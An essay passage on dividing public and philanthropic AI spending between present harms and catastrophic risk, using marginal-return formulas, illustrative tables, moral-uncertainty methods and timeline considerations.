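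A company that builds a very powerful model already has to manage its dangers, while a company that sells a biased hiring tool has at least another year to comply. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready and because it wanted to reduce costs for business. Neither reason concerns extinction, and weakening the duties on powerful models wouldn't have made the standards ready any sooner. The timetable alone therefore doesn't show that catastrophic risk took priority over present harms.

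The clearer contrast is between two present harms. Nudification became a scandal after users of Grok made millions of sexualised images, and within a year the EU had a ban in force. The EU postponed its rules on discrimination by hiring tools, whose victims seldom know about it. Catastrophic risk and present harms didn't visibly compete in this case or help each other much. They may compete later within the Commission, if the same few technical experts have to enforce both sets of rules.

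### The 2026 midterm elections

In the US elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, rather than on extinction. Two of these themes did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027.

Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), treats AI as a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, partly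 because campaign groups that favour safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

Both could be right, since legislators often act on an issue that decided few votes if they think it could decide more next time. If Congress is responding mainly to voters' anger about their bills and about chatbots, it may pass laws on those subjects, but the campaign groups' wider aims have a better chance if the groups' success matters more. President Trump, who would have to sign any such law, has so far favoured fewer rules for AI.

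This case offers more hope than the other that the causes help each other. People worried about present harms put AI on the agenda, and members of Congress who want to regulate the most powerful models can now use the resulting hearings and public interest. They would have had some success without the election, though. Illinois already had a law requiring independent audits, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute was citing in July.

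The help also takes up committee time. A hearing on electricity prices uses a day that could have gone to loss of control, and a bill on children's chatbots might pass alone because it is the easiest to agree on. The bills that leave committee in 2027 will be a better test than any election analysis, because they will show whether legislators have placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models or only set rules for data centres and companion apps.

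## Setting the division and revising it

The ministry's $100 million is far too small to change national consumption, so it can ignore the hurdle rule for large programmes and judge each project on its own benefit and cost. It should give each million to whichever list will do more good with it, until another million would do equal good on either.

Economists call this equalising marginal returns. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applies it to global health. Suppose a grantmaker can fight either malaria in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in the region in 2019, and preventive medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child a year, so the grantmaker should start there. It should fund both only once another dollar would save as many children from cancer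 as from malaria. Oehlsen notes that no existing foundation is large enough to reach that point.

The foundation's staff can't compare every project with every other, so they set a bar, which is the return they expect from their least effective grant. In 2021 the bar was 1,000, meaning each dollar had to do 1,000 times as much good as giving it to someone with an income of $50,000. The staff save the money when nothing meets the bar, and they lower the bar if that keeps happening. A ministry could use one bar for both its lists, which would be simpler than arguing about the split directly.

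The rule concerns the effect of the next dollar, which can be very different from the effect of a whole programme. Suppose the first $10 million spent on warning fraud victims saved $110 million, but the team has dealt with the easy cases and another $10 million would save only $15 million. The first $10 million spent on a new test of AI agents would bring benefits worth $30 million. The fraud programme has done more good in total, and closing it would be a mistake, but the next $10 million should go to the test. Similarly, showing that extinction would be the worst possible outcome establishes how much is at stake in total, but it does little to help the ministry estimate what another $1 million would achieve.

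### An 80–20 split

To estimate the split without listing every possible project, the ministry needs to know how quickly returns fall as spending rises. A common assumption is that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $20 million to $40 million. Economists call this pattern logarithmic returns.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that logarithmic returns are a good approximation in fields with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously. For illustration, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Solving the cheapest ten takes $10 million, the cheapest twenty $110 million and all thirty about $1.1 billion. Researchers therefore solve ten more problems each time spending rises roughly tenfold. If harder problems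 are no more valuable than easy ones, each tenfold rise brings the same benefit.

Let a be spending on present harms and b spending on catastrophic risk, and let A and B here stand for the value of doubling each. The total benefit is then, apart from a constant,

A × log₂(a) + B × log₂(b)

One more dollar adds A/(a × ln 2) on the first side and B/(b × ln 2) on the second. These are equal when A/a = B/b, so each side's share of the budget is proportional to the value of doubling its spending:

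share for catastrophic risk = B/(A + B)

Suppose, for illustration, that doubling catastrophe work would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. On Jones's baseline, remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 1.2% of one year's consumption. Doubling work on present harms would remove harm worth 0.3% of a year's consumption. The table also shows two variations.

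| Case | Value of doubling catastrophe work | Value of doubling present-harm work | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.2% | 0.3% | 80 to 20 |
| Catastrophe work lowers the risk a tenth as much | 0.12% | 0.3% | 29 to 71 |
| Present-harm work also lowers extinction risk by 0.002 points | 1.2% | 0.54% | 69 to 31 |

In the starting case, the ministry spends $80 million on catastrophic risk and $20 million on present harms. Moving $10 million from present harms to catastrophic risk would gain 0.20% of a year's consumption and lose 0.30%. Moving $10 million the other way would gain 0.18% and lose 0.23%. From an equal split, moving $10 million to catastrophic risk would gain 0.32% and lose only 0.10%.

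The best split depends only on the ratio of the two values. In the United States, 1.2% of consumption is about $250 billion, and nobody should expect that much from an extra $80 million. But if both values were a thousand times smaller, the best split would still be 80 to 20.

The best split depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. Suppose that, with equal spending on each side, the last dollar spent on catastrophic risk does four times as much good as the last dollar spent on present harms. Under logarithmic returns, doubling the spending on either side halves the value of its last dollar, and the best split is 80% for catastrophic risk and 20% for present harms. If doubling reduces that value by only 29%, the best split is 94 to 6, and if it reduces it by 75%, 67 to 33. If returns don't fall at all, everything should go to catastrophic risk.

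Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. AI safety could be such a field, since a reliable way to control very capable systems might be worth more than everything else researchers find.

Returns can also rise before they fall. Half a testing laboratory is useless, and a research team may need several years of funding before it has any chance of success. *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2007) finds that when returns rise at first, a sufficiently small budget should go entirely to one project. So if the ministry's $20 million for present harms could pay for either one good programme or two that were too small to work, the ministry should fund the one good programme. A charity with $200,000 might reasonably spend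 all of it on one kind of harm.

### Which estimate to study first

The ministry can use the same formula to find which estimate is most worth improving. For each row of this table, I assume one estimate has two equally likely values and the others stay as in the starting case. Without a study, the ministry has to use the average of the two values. The last column shows how much better it would do, on average, if it knew the true value. The ranges are illustrative.

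| Uncertain estimate | Possible values | Best share for catastrophic risk | Value of knowing, % of a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk from doubling catastrophe work | 0.001 or 0.01 points | 29% or 80% | 0.14 |
| Harm removed by doubling present-harm work | 0.15% or 0.6% | 89% or 67% | 0.08 |
| Fall in extinction risk from doubling present-harm work | 0 or 0.002 points | 80% or 69% | 0.02 |

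Knowing what catastrophe work achieves is worth the most, partly because the range of possible values is so wide. But a trial of fraud warnings or chatbot safeguards could give a clear answer within a year or two, while a study of work on extinction risk might not. With these ranges, that study would need about a 60% chance of giving a clear answer to be worth as much as a conclusive trial.

The real range is probably wider than tenfold. Jones's estimate of the cost of the same reduction in risk differs from Shulman and Thornley's by a factor of at least 25. If the range is a hundredfold, knowing the answer is worth 0.25%, and the study needs only about a one in three chance of success. I would therefore study catastrophe work first, starting with specific programmes whose intermediate results researchers can measure, such as monitoring AI agents. The trials cost little compared with the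 whole budget, so the ministry should probably pay for them too. Studying the effect of present harms on extinction risk can wait, unless someone finds a reason to think the effect is much larger than the estimate in the table.

### When people disagree about what matters

The formula needs a single scale for both kinds of benefit. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about that scale, for example because one counts future people and another thinks no benefit can make up for violating someone's rights.

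Suppose a minister finds two moral views equally plausible. On the first, only protecting people's rights today matters, and on the second, only preventing extinction does. The minister can spend the whole budget on audits of hiring tools, research on controlling AI, or a measure that helps with both aims. Audits would be worth 10 on the first view and 0 on the second, control research 0 and 10, and the shared measure 7 on both. The last column of the table shows what happens if all the values on the second view are a thousand times larger, perhaps because it includes the interests of future generations.

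| Method | Both views use similar numbers | Second view's numbers are 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | All to the shared measure | All to control research |
| Split in proportion to belief | Half to audits, half to control research | Half to audits, half to control research |
| Bargaining | All to the shared measure | All to the shared measure |

**Maximising expected value.** The minister multiplies each view's valuation of an option by the probability that the view is correct, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This treats doubt about values like doubt about facts. The main objection is that the method can be fanatical, meaning that a view with a tiny probability can determine the choice if the values it assigns are large enough. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example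 of someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, maximising expected value leads her to spend nearly all her time and money helping them.

One could reply that every way of avoiding fanaticism may have equally strange results, such as refusing to accept a slightly smaller chance of success for an enormously larger prize. I think a better reply is to rescale the views so that their valuations of the available options vary equally. In the minister's case, this would remove the factor of 1,000, and the shared measure would again rank first. But the scale then depends on which options are listed, so adding a project that nobody intends to fund can change the decision.

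**Worldview diversification.** Coefficient Giving divides its money between several sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. The foundation therefore doesn't apply the bar from Oehlsen's paper to everything it funds. It argues that there may be no neutral scale for comparing the four. It also argues that returns fall within each, so concentrating on one would fund weak projects there and leave strong ones elsewhere unfunded. In 2016, Open Philanthropy also argued that people with different values would probably agree to such a division if they didn't know which of them would control a large fortune.

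Critics could object that the shares are arbitrary. Coefficient Giving admits that it has no precise formula and that it fails to do the most good by any single standard. It accepts this because nobody can show which standard is right. That is a reasonable answer for a foundation that spends its donors' money, but a ministry has to explain its budget to taxpayers.

A more serious problem is that the shares can work against each other. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor who is torn between wanting more births and wanting fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. On either view, buying malaria nets would have been better. A funder could make the same mistake with AI by using one share to speed up its development and another to slow it down.

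**Bargaining.** Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each view an imaginary representative, who controls a share of the money in proportion to how plausible the view is. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make a deal. In the minister's case, each controls half the budget. Spending separately gives each view a result worth 5, while funding the shared measure together gives each 7, so they make a deal. The rule for choosing between possible deals, called the Nash bargaining solution, is to take the one with the largest product of the views' gains. Multiplying one view's numbers by 1,000 multiplies every product by 1,000, so the choice stays the same.

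This resembles an older proposal to treat moral theories as delegates in a parliament. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits that proposal to Nick Bostrom and others. If the delegates decided by simple majority, a view with 51% of the seats could take the whole budget. Bargaining avoids this because each representative can refuse a bad deal.

The main weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on which decisions the representatives discuss together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk, and must also choose between killing one person and letting two die. She finds two theories equally plausible. Under one, the choice about the money matters much more, and under the other, the choice about killing does. If she treats the choices separately, bargaining leads to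 a coin toss for each. If she treats them together, each representative concedes the choice that matters less under its theory, so she gives the money to reducing extinction risk and kills nobody.

A ministry could settle its money, staff and legislative plans in one negotiation each year, which would deal with much of the problem that nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, under their version, tossing a coin for the whole budget is as good as splitting it, although few people who want to split it would accept the coin toss. In 2019 they leaned towards maximising expected value with rescaled views. The published paper calls it an open question which of the two methods is better.

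When committee members really disagree, I prefer bargaining. They can make a deal without first agreeing on a common scale, and trying to reach a deal gives them a reason to search for shared measures. Each member can still use the formula for logarithmic returns to work out what to ask for.

### How timing changes the split

If very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, work on catastrophic risk looks more urgent, but the ministry also has less time to make the work effective. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if AI reaches that point in 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers who can start at once matter most at the short end of that range, while money matters more at the long end because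 new organisations need time to hire and train people.

Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if the arrival date is 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At 50%, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the earlier one. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the estimate depends on judgements about which governments would lead. But the note's point about money is good. If the ministry can't find anyone to hire, doubling the catastrophe budget might achieve only half as much as planned, and the best split in the starting case would then fall from 80–20 to 67–33.

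Foundations also have to decide how much of their capital to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders of AI safety should together spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model, which it acknowledges is wrong in some ways, and never recommends spending more than 5%, even if powerful AI arrives soon. In both models, short timelines favour faster spending, but neither is reliable enough to set a rate.

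A spending plan does worse if it assumes the wrong date for powerful AI, whether too early or too late. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considers a funder who is almost certain that powerful AI is some way off and then becomes almost certain that it will come soon. Changing the spending plan to match improves the result by 40% in his model, and changing it after the opposite shift in belief improves the result by 20%.

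Timelines also matter to people who work only on present harms. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* advises them to favour projects that work quickly, because advanced AI might make slow ones useless. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of this happening each year. A benefit that arrives in one year then keeps 90% of its expected value, while one that arrives in ten years keeps only 35%. This discount counts against slow reforms much more than a 1% yearly risk of extinction does, although the total effort devoted to present harms might not change much.

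**Lasting institutions.** An inspectorate that takes three years to build can't help with a danger that arrives in two. If the danger arrives in ten, the inspectorate will have seven years of experience, and it can deal with present harms in the meantime. Forethought points out that some work for a distant danger has to start early. Even a ministry that thinks the short timeline is more likely should begin some slow projects. Because a permanent office is hard to close, the ministry could start with a small one, give it a review date, and let it grow if the evidence supports it.

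**The option to wait.** The ministry can spend part of the money now and decide on the rest later. In the earlier example, catastrophe work should get either 80% or 29% of the money, depending on how well it works. Either way, it should get at least $29 million, and present harms should get at least $20 million. The ministry can spend those sums now and hold the other $51 million until a study is finished. Waiting makes sense if the study is likely to change the decision and the delay does little damage. It makes much less sense during an emergency like the Grok episode, or if the ministry has to return unspent money at the end of the year.

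### Why a laboratory, a ministry and a foundation may differ

An AI laboratory has a special duty to the people its products hurt. A company whose chatbot encourages self-harm can't excuse itself by saying that the money did more good elsewhere. The laboratory should repair such faults first, and only then decide where additional money would do the most good. It is also the only organisation that can fully test its unreleased models, so after those repairs it should probably spend more on controlling them than a ministry would, and leave public education or support for fraud victims to others.

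Legal liability supports only part of this. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then have to pay for injuries the agent causes, even if the company wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses. A laboratory that considered only this law would work hard to prevent dangerous medical advice and neglect financial losses.

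Accidents before release are another gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports a growing debate over who should be responsible when an agent causes harm during testing. The EU has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI liability law, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among lawmakers over whether to bring such rules back. Until they decide, a laboratory can't use its legal exposure as a guide to how much work to do on catastrophic risk.

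The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the budget more directly by asking developers to give staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code asks for "appropriate" resources, so companies can't neglect this work completely but can still choose how much to give it.

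A ministry answers to its own citizens. If it follows Shulman and Thornley and bases its spending on what those citizens would pay, the minister's private moral views should affect its division of effort less than donors' views affect a foundation's.

This duty creates a problem for small countries. Suppose 80–20 is the best split for the United States, and an equally rich country has a twentieth of the people (again illustrative). A dollar that lowers the risk of extinction saves a twentieth as many of its citizens in expectation. If a dollar spent on its fraud hotline does as much good as in the United States, the ratio of the two values falls from 4 to 0.2, and catastrophe work gets only 17% of the budget. Every small country could reason the same way, and together they would spend too little. An agreement in which each pays if the others do would benefit all their citizens, so a ministry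 can join one without neglecting its duty.

A foundation has more freedom to fund what others leave out. Oehlsen recommends looking for people whom markets and democratic governments serve badly. For AI, these might include rejected job applicants who don't know a tool scored them, and people who will bear part of the risk from another country's laboratories.

Other funders' spending can reverse a foundation's split, because returns depend on all the money in a field. Suppose the best division of the total is 80 percent for catastrophic risk and 20 percent for present harms. Other funders spend $400 million on catastrophic risk and $50 million on present harms, and a foundation has $100 million to add. The total will be $550 million, of which $440 million should go to catastrophic risk and $110 million to present harms. The foundation should therefore give $40 million to catastrophic risk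 and $60 million to present harms. Giving more to present harms would not mean that the foundation considers them more important.

But other funders may respond by giving less. If the foundation's $60 million leads them to withdraw $30 million from the same charities, those charities gain only $30 million. *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities* similarly argues that when donors choose from a shared list of recommended projects, one donor's money displaces another's, so it matters little who pays for the most exciting project. A foundation can limit the problem by telling other funders its plans before they set their budgets.

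### Signs of a bad allocation

**A budget division can change without changing the work.** If a ministry announces that catastrophe work will rise from half its budget to 80% but still funds the same teams to do the same tasks, it has only relabeled its projects. Reclassifying a filter against abuse imagery as catastrophe work, for example, doesn't make it help prevent loss of control. An outside reviewer can check for relabeling by hiding the labels and asking what each team will do, what it will measure, and which kind of harm its results would reduce.

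**A measure that serves both aims can be counted twice by mistake.** If a $10 million training programme appears in full under both headings, the ministry will seem to spend $110 million from a budget of $100 million. The ministry should enter the cost once and list the two benefits separately. Double-counted benefits are harder to notice. In the case where present-harm work also lowers extinction risk, the 0.54% value of doubling that work already included 0.24% for the effect on extinction risk. An analyst who added the 0.24% again would raise the share for present harms from 31% to 39%.

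An equal split between present harms and catastrophic risk is suspicious because it may be a compromise between two departments, though it may also be right. If the staff can't name the last project they funded and the first one they rejected on each side, they haven't compared what the next dollar would do. A large difference in returns between those projects is a reason to move money. For example, if the last catastrophe project returned $3 for each dollar and a rejected fraud project would have returned $8, the ministry should move money to fraud, even if its overall split came from a careful calculation.

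A split that stays the same for five years, while AI systems and other funders' budgets change greatly, no longer depends on evidence. The ministry should write down in advance what findings would lead it to change the split, such as a trial in which fraud warnings save less than they cost, or a monitoring system that fails to catch disobedient agents. It should also record which projects it has stopped funding, since a ministry that only adds projects is probably keeping some that no longer meet its funding standard.

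Revising too much is also a mistake. If the high and low estimates of what catastrophe work achieves are equally likely, that work should get 69% of the budget. If good new evidence makes the high estimate three times as likely as the low one, the work's share should rise only to 76%. A ministry that moves half its money after one alarming incident, and moves it back when press coverage fades, will lose trained staff each time and finish few of its projects.
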